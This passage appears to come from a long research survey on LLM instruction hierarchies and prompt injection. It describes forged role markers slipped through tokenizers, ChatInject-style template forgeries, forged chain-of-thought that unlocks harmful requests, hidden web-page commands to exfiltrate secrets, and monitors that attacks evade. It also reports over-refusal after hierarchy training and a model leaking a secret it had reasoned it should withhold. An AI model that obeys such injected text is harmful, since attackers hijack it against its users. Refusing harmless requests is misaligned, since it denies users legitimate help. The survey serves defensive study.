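| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
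| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social authority, which models learn about from ordinary text in pretraining, influences them more than system and user roles do. Their results only partly support this. Each rule had the higher rank equally often, so a model that ignored rank would score 50%. A majority view clearly influenced all three models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern and the blog more often than the CEO and *Nature*. The low scores in the first column mean that the models usually followed the user's rule. In that test, the user's rule also came last and was next to the task, either of which could have made the models more likely to follow it.

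GPT-5-Mini's score of 84% before any extra training suggests that newer models handle conflicts between roles much better, although that test used different conversations. The result on social framing still matters for security, because anyone can claim to be a CEO in an email.

### Three places where a model can fail

A wrong final answer doesn't reveal what went wrong. Kariyappa and Suh looked for the cause in the written reasoning of Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took conflicts between a system and a user message from an existing benchmark and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. A language model judge then sorted each failure by the earliest step that broke:

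- *Identification*: the reasoning misses one of the instructions, or the fact that they conflict.
- *Resolution*: the reasoning notices the conflict but ranks the instructions wrongly.
- *Realization*: the reasoning ranks them correctly, and the answer breaks the rule anyway.

On formatting rules, Qwen3.6 mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when they were close together. With more text between them, it increasingly failed to mention the system instruction at all. Gemma 4 failed less often but shifted in the same direction. In the safety tests, where users tried to extract secrets or override protections, Qwen3.6 failed mainly by ranking the instructions wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly by reasoning correctly and then acting otherwise. In one example of the latter, a model noted that its answer must not contain a secret access code, then wrote out its system instructions as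 pseudocode, including the access code. These diagnoses are approximate because a written chain of thought is not a perfect record of what a model computes.

Distance alone between two conflicting instructions can make a model much less likely to obey the system prompt. In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma 4 to respond only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted, it nearly always answered correctly.

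Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors, both run by the same model. One checks the input for conflicts while the model is writing its reply, and restarts the reply with a warning if it finds any. The other reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The second monitor cut failures on formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. On the AgentDojo benchmark, both monitors reduced Gemma 4's attack success rate from 3.69% to zero.

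Attackers who adapted to the model's responses were harder to stop. The input monitor reduced their success against GPT-5.3 by 45%. Across the models, it had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, but the models followed the attacker's instructions despite being warned about the conflict. The input monitor increased Gemma 4's median response time by 17%, and the draft review increased it by 48%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the draft review also wrongly flagged 20.8% of the harmless requests in the safety tests.

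### Changing the ranking inside the model

Developers can also enforce the hierarchy without retraining, by intervening while the model runs. A language model contains many attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to the current position. For each earlier token t, a head has a weight αₜ and a value vector vₜ, and its output is the weighted sum Σ αₜvₜ. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents V-Steer, a method that edits the value vectors.

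After the model reads the prompt, V-Steer estimates how much the system instruction and the conflicting user instruction each contribute, through each attention head, to the model's choice of first word. In heads where the user instruction contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the system instruction's value vectors by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25. The model then writes its answer using the edited vectors, at almost normal speed.

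On the *Control Illusion* conflicts, V-Steer raised obedience to the system message from below 18% to 70–92% in three Llama and Qwen models. Zeng and colleagues also found that telling the model to always follow the system rule hardly changed which heads favoured the user, which helps explain why such instructions have so little effect. On a broader benchmark, V-Steer combined with a prompt about the hierarchy matched or beat a recent training method on three of four models. It did worse on safety conflicts. With Llama 3.1 8B, V-Steer alone scored 39.1%, compared with 85.5% for the best training-based method.

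V-Steer needs the two conflicting passages to be identified. A simpler version strengthens the entire system message and weakens the entire user message, but the user message also contains the task. This version lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Milder settings limited the loss to 1.9 points and still raised obedience from 6.8% to 60.6%. An email agent would have the same problem, because weakening the whole tool result would also weaken the email it is supposed to summarise.

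### When a model obeys the system prompt too well

A model could score perfectly on every conflict test by ignoring users. Wallace and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem: their trained model more often refused harmless questions about its system message and harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues measured the effect by leaving out the training tasks that penalise needless refusals. Without them, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on their safety tests dropped from 0.773 to 0.613. Even with those tasks included, GPT-5-Mini scored lower after training on OpenAI's own measure of how much users like the style of its answers.

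V-Steer similarly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores when the system and user messages agreed. The average fell by 2.0 points, but scores on the two kinds of safety task fell by 7.5 and 8.6 points.

Stronger obedience to the system message also gives more power to whoever writes it. When that message contained a safety policy, the training by Guo and colleagues reduced GPT-5-Mini's unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model improved because it followed the policy more closely, so it could also follow a careless or malicious system message more closely. *When Context Gets Root* explains that models learn to give more influence to any text with a privileged label, which makes correct labelling a security requirement.

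## Forged role markers and the tokenizer

The outsider in the email example controls only the text of one tool result, but could type role markers into it: the marker that ends a message, the marker that begins a new one, and then the word "system" or "user". If the model receives these characters as real markers, the tool result appears to end early, and the sentence about forwarding a file appears to come from someone entitled to ask for it.

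### One string, two encodings

The tokenizer, which runs on the server, determines whether a forged role marker reaches the model intact. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) describes how most tokenizers let forged markers through. Once the template has rendered the conversation as one string, the tokenizer searches that string for the text of every entry in a table of added tokens and replaces each match with the entry's reserved id. It then splits the remaining text into ordinary tokens. Because the search covers the whole string, a marker typed by a stranger gets the same id as one from the template.

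A tokenizer can encode the text of a role marker as one reserved token or as several ordinary ones. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the marker that opens an assistant message has the reserved id 32001. Willison (2024) shows in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* that a different tokenizer setting turns the same marker into six ordinary ids: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. Both versions decode to identical text, so a reader can't tell from a text-only log which one the model received.

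Yang and colleagues state the condition for safety formally. Let C be the set of reserved ids that the template uses, and let E(t) be the ids that the tokenizer produces from a text t. An attacker cannot forge a marker if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that the attacker could write.

The usual tokenizer fails this test on the simplest possible text, which is the marker's own spelling.

Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. The comparison is limited because a language model may act on a marker even when it arrives as ordinary text, whereas a database won't run text it receives purely as data. Fixing the tokenizer therefore doesn't necessarily stop the attack, and researchers have had to measure how much the reserved token contributes.

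### What serving software does by default

In August 2023, Hugging Face added an option called split_special_tokens, which makes the tokenizer encode the text of special tokens as ordinary tokens. Willison thought Hugging Face's function for applying a chat template should handle the problem automatically, but wanted confirmation. Yang and colleagues later tested 256 chat tokenizers from among the most downloaded models on a public hub. By default, all 256 turned marker text in a user message into a reserved id, and 99.6% also did so through the template function.

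According to the code documentation of MaxText, a library for training language models, OpenAI's tokenizer library tiktoken can respond to text that matches a role marker by raising an error, encoding the text as ordinary tokens, or encoding it as the special token. An error prevents the forgery, but an application that doesn't handle the error could fail on any email that quotes a marker.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) placed six chat and tool markers in untrusted text (user messages and tool results) on vLLM 0.11.0. The server passed all six to the model as reserved ids in both places.

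The same behaviour caused a security flaw in vLLM versions 0.6.1 to 0.19.1. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, a user could type the placeholder tokens for an image without attaching one. The server then looked for the missing image data, which could crash the process running the model. The crash is a narrower problem than forged role markers, and version 0.20.0 fixed it.

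### Attacks that imitate the template

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested how much an attacker gains by copying the model's own format. Their baseline was a plain-text injection with an attention-grabbing opening and a malicious instruction. The ChatInject version put the opening in a forged system message and the instruction in a forged user message, both inside one tool result. Across six open-weight models, the ChatInject version succeeded in an average of 32.05% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 5.18% for the baseline. On InjecAgent, the baseline succeeded 15.13% of the time and the ChatInject version 45.90%.

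The averages cover large differences between models. On AgentDojo, the rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 1.0% to 17.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. On InjecAgent, Grok-2 barely changed, from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Grok-2's template, which separates roles only lightly and so gives an attacker less to imitate. Clear markers help a model follow a conversation, but they may also be easier to forge convincingly.

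Forged markers also let an attacker invent a conversation. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which a user gradually persuades an assistant to carry out the malicious instruction. These dialogues succeeded in 52.33% of InjecAgent cases on average when formatted in the target model's own template.

Forged turns may work partly because models learn to answer the latest turn. In *Separator Injection Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four small models two questions in a single user message, then inserted a user marker between the questions. They scored each model's preference from 1, for following only the first question, to −1, for following only the last. The average score was 0.25 without the marker and −0.91 with it. They attribute this to training that scores a single response per turn, which gives a model little practice with several competing requests.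 Adding markers to existing manual injections raised their success by 18.2% on average.

An attacker doesn't have to know the target's template. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 78 public templates, generated more than 20,000 variants, and used an automated search to find those that worked best on closed models. The resulting attacks succeeded in 79.76% of AgentDojo cases on average, about twice the rate of ChatInject in the same tests. Filtering tag-like markers out of tool results lowered the success rate against Qwen-Flash in office tasks only from 55.84% to 50.00%.

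Deng and colleagues also tested 942 commercial agents inside a large technology company and found 70 vulnerabilities, some of which let an attacker run commands or extract private data. These agents all came from one company, so the proportion with vulnerabilities may differ elsewhere. In a separate case, they placed a forged template in the comments of a public web page. When an agent on Alibaba's cloud read the page to summarise it, the attacker gained full control of the agent's cloud desktop.

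### The same text with and without reserved tokens

A forged template gives the model two things at once: text that looks like a new message, and possibly the reserved ids that mark one. Zhan and colleagues separated them by keeping every character of the attack fixed and changing only the ids. The forged block closed the tool result, opened a system message with the attacker's instruction, and then opened a user message. Zhan and colleagues encoded it in three ways:

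- *Reserved*: the markers keep their reserved ids, as they would by default.
- *Split*: the markers become ordinary tokens.
- *Matched*: the markers keep their reserved ids, but the researchers cut some ordinary words near the start of the tool result into smaller pieces than usual.

The matched version is a control. Splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the input, and an unusual token sequence might change a model's behaviour by itself. The matched version has exactly as many tokens as the split version, so the difference between them shows what the reserved ids are worth. Zhan and colleagues call this difference the identity gap:

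Δ = attack success rate (matched) − attack success rate (split)

The main experiment used InjecAgent, with 400 cases for each of its two attack types. In direct harm, the injected instruction is to call a harmful tool, and in data stealing it is to extract the user's data. A fourth version of the attack replaced the markers with plain words such as "System:". Each model generated the most probable token at every step. Zhan and colleagues ran every comparison three to five times and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant in every run.

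| Model | Attack type | Matched | Split | Plain words | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Data stealing | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
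| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |

On three of the four model families, the reserved ids accounted for most of the attack's success. On Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS, a forged template without them did worse than plain role labels. The extra tokens made almost no difference, as the matched and reserved versions were at most 1.7 points apart. Only the data-stealing gap on Qwen3-8B was not statistically significant.

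Qwen3-8B mostly relies on the spelling of the markers. When Zhan and colleagues split the markers and also capitalised the first letter of each, the attack lost 39.1 points on this model. On the other models, the same change shifted the result by less than 10 points in either direction. Qwen3-8B had apparently learned to recognise its own markers even when they are split.

The name of the forged role mattered less than the boundary. Replacing "system" with "user" in the forged block changed the gap by no more than 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1. But on GLM-4.5, the gap was 25 points smaller with a forged user message, because splitting the markers weakened that version less.

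### Where the reserved token gets its influence

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the marker's learned vector alone causes the effect. They kept the token sequence the same but replaced the vector at each forged marker. The table gives attack success rates for direct harm, this time on all 510 cases.

| Vector at the marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own vector | 84.1% | 98.2% |
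| Average of the vectors for its ordinary tokens | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| Closest ordinary token's vector | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| A different reserved token's vector | 86.9% | 96.1% |

A reserved token that normally marks something else worked about as well as the correct one. On Llama 3.1, the vector of an ordinary token close to the marker's vector also worked about as well. The model therefore seems to respond to a region of its vector space, and a vector can be in that region without belonging to a reserved token. On Qwen3-8B, neither of the ordinary tokens' vectors fully restored the attack.

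Instruction tuning appears to create this response. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions. Base models don't reliably end a turn, so the researchers supplied the opening of a tool call and measured how much higher each model scored the attacker's tool than the user's, using the raw scores that models convert into probabilities. Reserved markers gave the attacker no meaningful advantage over split ones in any base model, and were a disadvantage in two, but they gave the attacker an advantage in all three tuned models. The difference between reserved and split markers rose from 0.15 to 7.82 for Qwen3-1.7B and from −2.60 to 0.33 for Seed-OSS-36B.

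A plausible explanation is that reserved markers occur only at real message boundaries in the tuning data. A model can then learn that a marker's vector always means a new message has begun, and nothing in training teaches it that an untrusted party could have inserted the marker.

Without the reserved vector, a model must infer from the text that a new message has begun, and Qwen3-8B seems to do so in its written reasoning. When Zhan and colleagues turned reasoning off, the success rate of the split attack fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. The attack with reserved ids became slightly more successful, so the gap between the two attacks grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. On Qwen3-32B, the gap roughly doubled, from 17.6 to 34.7 points. Developers often turn reasoning off to save time, which makes the server's encoding of markers matter much more.

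The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, where an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's whole task. Across 409 pairings of a user task with an attack, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B, partly because the attack succeeded less often to begin with. Splitting the markers still reduced the attack success rate from 30.2% to 4.7% for Qwen3-8B on the travel tasks, and from 19.1% to 6.7% for Llama 3.1 on the banking tasks.

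### Why an earlier study found no effect

Deng and colleagues had already tried splitting markers into one token per character on Qwen3-8B. The probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call fell from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like tags, not on special tokens.

Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement and found that it couldn't have shown much of a fall. Deng and colleagues had kept only cases where the forged template already worked and a plain injection failed. On such cases, Zhan and colleagues supplied the opening of a tool call and measured the probability that the attacker's tool would come next. For Qwen3-8B, the probability started above 99% in every case, and splitting lowered the average by only 0.14 percentage points. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 95.52% to 55.72%.

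When Qwen3-8B wrote its whole response rather than continuing from a supplied start of a tool call, splitting the markers into single characters reduced attack success by 54.2 points. Supplying the start of a call hides cases where the model would not have made one. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence on whether reserved tokens matter, although Deng and colleagues were right that tag-like text strongly affects this model.

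### When the reserved token adds little

Yang and colleagues found that reserved tokens had a much smaller effect in some conditions, including on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave five models simple tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a passage. The system message described the task, and the user message contained the passage and an instruction to output a certain string. The instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time without any markers. Placing it in a forged user message raised the rate to 92.8% when the markers were ordinary tokens and to 99.9% when they were reserved tokens. Making the instruction look like a new message therefore added 30.4 points, while using reserved tokens added only another 7.1.

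The results changed when the researchers added a warning to the system message, saying that the user message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. The attack success rates with the warning were:

| Model | No markers | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
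| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the reserved ids added 0.3 points without the warning and 48.3 with it. They matter most when the model would otherwise resist. If the model already obeys instructions in the passage, as gpt-oss-20b did, a better forgery can add little. The position of the attack may also help explain the difference between the two studies. Yang and colleagues put the attacker's text in a user message, which already has some authority, while the forged block in Zhan and colleagues' experiment had to escape from a tool result.

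Removing the reserved ids, so that role markers are split into ordinary tokens, closes one route of attack but can make other attacks more successful. When Yang and colleagues forged a system message instead of a user message and left out the warning, the average success rate rose from 46.9% with reserved ids to 68.0% without them. Without reserved ids, the forged text stays inside the message that the model is answering, and the model may be more likely to act on it there.

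### Tool markers that the option misses

Hugging Face's option splits only the added tokens that a tokenizer's configuration declares special. This gap is especially important for agents because many developers don't declare tool-protocol tokens, the markers around tool calls and tool results, as special. Text that spells one of these markers still becomes a single reserved token when the option is on, and the software raises no error.

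Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their criteria. Many share a tokenizer, so there were 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 models, the option missed at least one tool-protocol token that an attacker could use. The count includes markers for a model's reasoning. These configurations had a median of four missed tokens. Qwen3 had six and DeepSeek-V3.1 had thirteen, while Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss had none.

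Yang and colleagues found similar results in their audit, with 56.6% of the tokenizers remaining open to forgery with the option on. The share was 84.7% for Qwen models and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The two audits probably cover many of the same models, so their estimates are not independent.

An attacker can use these missed tokens. Zhan and colleagues built a forged block entirely from them, which closed the real tool result and opened a fake one. Keeping the markers intact raised attack success by 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tested. On every model, the fake result succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged system message. But turning on the option would have blocked only the forged system message, and a developer who did so might reasonably believe that the mail agent was safe from both.

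### A tokenizer that cannot produce markers from text

A more reliable fix is to encode the template and the messages separately. In Yang and colleagues' method, nameless tokenization, the software inserts reserved ids directly wherever the template has a marker. It encodes all message text with a copy of the tokenizer whose table of added tokens is empty. No message text can then produce a reserved id, so the developer doesn't have to maintain a list of forbidden strings.

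Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and checked its effect on harmless text. It changed no tokens in 545 tool results from AgentDojo. Agents completed 69.0% of the ordinary tasks with it and 64.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also warn against calling the underlying byte-pair encoder directly, because this can silently drop spaces and emoji. For a few models, such as Kimi-K2, the encoder needs an extra step because the reserved ids are part of the base vocabulary.

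The alternative, deleting marker text from messages, damages legitimate content. A programmer may want an agent to explain a log file that contains markers. Yang and colleagues tested models on copying, counting and editing text that contains markers. Accuracy was 8.5% with ordinary tokenization, 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers, and 59.9% with nameless tokenization.

For the mail agent, the server would have to encode the email before joining it to the other messages, because a combined string doesn't show which markers came from the template. The application's message list already records where each message starts and ends, so this fix needs no retraining and no new information from the developer.

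The encoder does not stop an attacker who adapts. When Zhan and colleagues let an attacker search for alternative spellings of the role markers, the best ones had success rates within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended rate. On three of the four models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens with vectors close to those of the real markers. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that such tokens can get jailbreaks past filters for special tokens. A server can keep all reserved ids out of untrusted text, but it can't ban these ordinary tokens, because the model needs them to read normal text.

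## How models recognise roles internally

An outsider can attack the mail agent without forging any role markers, because the sentence about forwarding a file may sound like something the user would write. Keeping reserved ids out of the email doesn't prevent this, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenizer doesn't stop injections in plain language. The role markers around the email are still correct, so whether the attack works depends on how much the model relies on them to tell who is speaking.

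An agent that forwards the file may have mistaken the email for a user message, or it may have recognised the email as tool output and obeyed it anyway. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to distinguish them by looking at the model's internal computations.

### Reading a role from a hidden state

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden state also depends on the text before the token, so the word "forward" can have different hidden states in an email and in a user's request.

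A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a hidden state, without changing the model. A probe for roles computes

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

where h is the hidden state, and the probe learns a list of weights wᵣ and a constant bᵣ for each role r. The sum runs over all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1.

In ordinary conversations, text inside user markers also tends to sound like a user, so a probe could learn either cue. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in turn in the markers for the system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning roles. Since the words were identical in every copy, the probe could learn only from the effect of the markers. They excluded the markers' own hidden states and added filler text so that position would not reveal the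 role.

The trained probe assigns every token a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "Userness" and the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought.

### When style and markers disagree

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the final answers. The reasoning still scored 83% when they removed all the markers. When they put the whole conversation inside one user message, the model's reasoning text scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

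That was a single conversation, but a larger test gave similar results. Ye and colleagues compared how users' words from 200 conversations scored inside user markers and inside tool markers. Putting a user's words inside tool markers resembles an indirect injection that sounds like a user's request.

| Model | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
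| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The probe distinguished identical passages with different markers, so the models do represent the markers internally. But when text has a recognisable style, the style affects the score much more than the markers do. The probe has to divide 100% among the roles it was trained to identify, even for text with no markers, so its percentages don't measure the model's own confidence in a role.

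For the system role, position matters more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system message at token 100. In gpt-oss-20b, that message had a system score of about 5%, while unmarked text at the beginning scored close to 100%. They also tested 160 conflicts between system and user instructions. The balance between system and user scores was a better predictor than prompt length of which instruction the model would follow.

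### Forged reasoning

To test whether these scores matter for behaviour, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that imitates the target model's chain of thought. A second model writes a paragraph in that style, concluding that a harmful request is allowed, and the attacker puts it in the user message with the request. If the target treats the paragraph as its own reasoning, it may act on the conclusion without checking it.

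On 313 harmful requests, this succeeded about 60% of the time on average across six OpenAI models from 2025. The same requests without the forged reasoning succeeded at most 4% of the time. Two variations help explain why:

- *Absurd justifications.* The forged reasoning allowed the request for an irrelevant reason, such as the colour of the user's shirt. This worked 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible reasons.
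- *Style removal.* The second model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping the argument. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

The drop is unlikely to have occurred because rewriting made the text less persuasive, since the absurd justifications showed that the quality of the argument hardly affected the result. Small changes in wording did affect it. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing the phrase "The user", which is common in the model's reasoning, reduced attack success from 61% to 42%. Turning the clipped fragments into full sentences reduced it to 26%.

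The probe scores changed in the same direction. The forged paragraphs averaged a reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. After the rewrite, the forgeries scored 29%. Ye and colleagues grouped all 626 attempts, with and without the style, by reasoning score. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest.

### Role scores and attacks on agents

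In the next test, which was closer to the mail example, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command was always the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates. Some templates included a statement that the command came from the user, some imitated other models' chat formats, and some did not indicate a role.

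The researchers measured the average user score of the command's own tokens before the agent had written anything. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. An outsider could therefore gain some authority by writing in the email that the next sentence comes from the user.

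A template that names the user might also work for some reason unrelated to the score, so Ye and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for the stated role. A user score 10 percentage points higher was still associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

### Shortcuts learned in training

Training a model on conflicts between roles doesn't guarantee that it learns to use role markers. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, then gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests. They added a sentence telling the model to ignore that restriction, either in the user message, where it should have no effect, or in the system message, where it should lift the restriction. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2%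 when it was in the system message, compared with 100% and 74% without the fine-tuning. The training had apparently taught the model to refuse in response to the sentence, whichever message it was in.

In their main experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could pass for either data or an instruction. In one example, the system message asks the model to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct response is "Hypothetical". The training data contained no attacks, so a model could not resist the attacks in later tests by recognising them from training.

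Resistance improved, but partly because the model learned two shortcuts. One was to treat certain types of task as instructions regardless of role, so swapping the contents of the system and user messages left the output largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised Llama's resistance from 33% to 96% on one set of attempts to extract its system prompt.

The retrained model relied on closeness to the start of the text. In a password-checking test, it resisted every attack when the system message began with the task. Putting a few general sentences before the task reduced its success to below 50%. The model also became gradually worse when the researchers changed only the numbers that encode each token's position, so position itself must have contributed.

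Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that role markers are a weak signal because they are rare in pretraining data, whereas pretrained models already treat the first tokens of a text specially. Training the markers' own vectors along with the model raised resistance to the same extraction attacks only from 33% to 35%. Changing the position numbers to put a wide gap between the two roles raised it to 62%.

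These were small training runs that adjusted only part of each model's attention weights. Large developers train on far more data, and their models may learn to use the markers better. Still, the position shortcut matches what Ye and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI trained.

### Whether the role score causes the behaviour

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but the rest of the model may not use it. Ye and colleagues changed the text and observed the role scores and whether the attacks worked, but they never changed the role scores directly. Some other property of the text could therefore both raise the score and make the attack work.

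In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared role probes with other internal signals on two newer models, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts for each. Their version of the role probe measured how much the untrusted text resembled system text. The table gives the probability that a signal scores a random injection above a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

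| Signal | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifting away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe (system score) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Probe trained to detect injections | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, as the role-confusion account predicts. The probe trained to detect injections was better at detecting failed attacks, perhaps because a model can more easily reject an attack that it recognises. But on both models, the shift in attention was a better sign of success than the role score. A high role score might therefore be only one of several changes that occur when a model starts to follow an injection.

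Gupta and Tembey warn that differences in wording, length or type of attack could also explain some of these patterns. They had also made some failed attacks succeed by adding text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, and this could have affected the role scores of the successful group. They recommend tests with matched attacks and direct changes to the model's internal state.

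### Whether larger models notice tampering

Ye and colleagues conclude that, to a model, sounding like a role is "indistinguishable from being one". But they ran their probes on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and some frontier models can partly distinguish the two. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when someone else has written part of an assistant message. This situation is the reverse of the forged-reasoning attack, because the markers correctly indicate the assistant but the words come from elsewhere.

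The researchers asked about harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions that the model answered consistently across seven wordings. They inserted text favouring the opposite answer, let the model continue, and then asked whether any of its earlier words had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. With the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

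Models did not always resist the alterations they detected, or detect the ones they resisted. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its original preference in 48.6% of cases with altered reasoning, often without identifying the text as foreign. In other cases it identified the insertion and still followed it. Models also rarely mentioned alterations unprompted. In a separate test where the researchers simply asked them to continue an altered conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever said that something was wrong.

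Style was again an important cue. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it. Giving the writer of the insertions examples of the target model's responses reduced detection, so an attacker who can imitate a model well may evade detection here too. Rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether the models resisted the inserted reasoning. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. In one set of coding transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 also cited hidden tags that the testing software had left in messages from another model.

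### Style and reserved tokens as sources of authority

The probe results seem to conflict with experiments by Zhan and colleagues. In those experiments, removing the reserved ids from forged markers, while changing nothing else, greatly weakened the attack on three of four model families. If models mostly ignored markers, removing the ids should have made little difference.

The choice of models may be part of the explanation. Ye and colleagues probed only one model from a family that Zhan and colleagues also tested, Qwen3, and the two studies' results for that family are fairly consistent. Zhan and colleagues found that on Qwen3-8B, the text of the forged markers mattered much more than their reserved ids, at least with reasoning turned on. Neither group ran role probes on Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS, the models on which the reserved ids mattered most.

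The two studies also used markers differently. Ye and colleagues changed the real markers around a long stretch of text, while Zhan and colleagues placed forged markers right next to the attacker's instruction. A model could respond strongly to a marker that opens a new message, yet several hundred tokens later be influenced more by the text's style than by that marker.

Ye and colleagues changed the real markers only when measuring hidden states. In their attack experiments, they changed the text. Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and counted the attacker's tool calls, but did not measure role scores. These experiments therefore leave open whether style and reserved tokens influence the same internal representation of who is speaking or work through separate mechanisms.

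An experiment to separate these accounts would run one set of attacks on the same models and vary three things:

1. *Style*: the instruction sounds like a user's request or like part of a document, with the same meaning.
2. *Markers*: the forged markers have reserved ids or consist of ordinary tokens, with the total number of tokens held equal.
3. *Role score*: the researchers either leave the hidden states alone or edit them so that the instruction's role scores stay at a fixed level.

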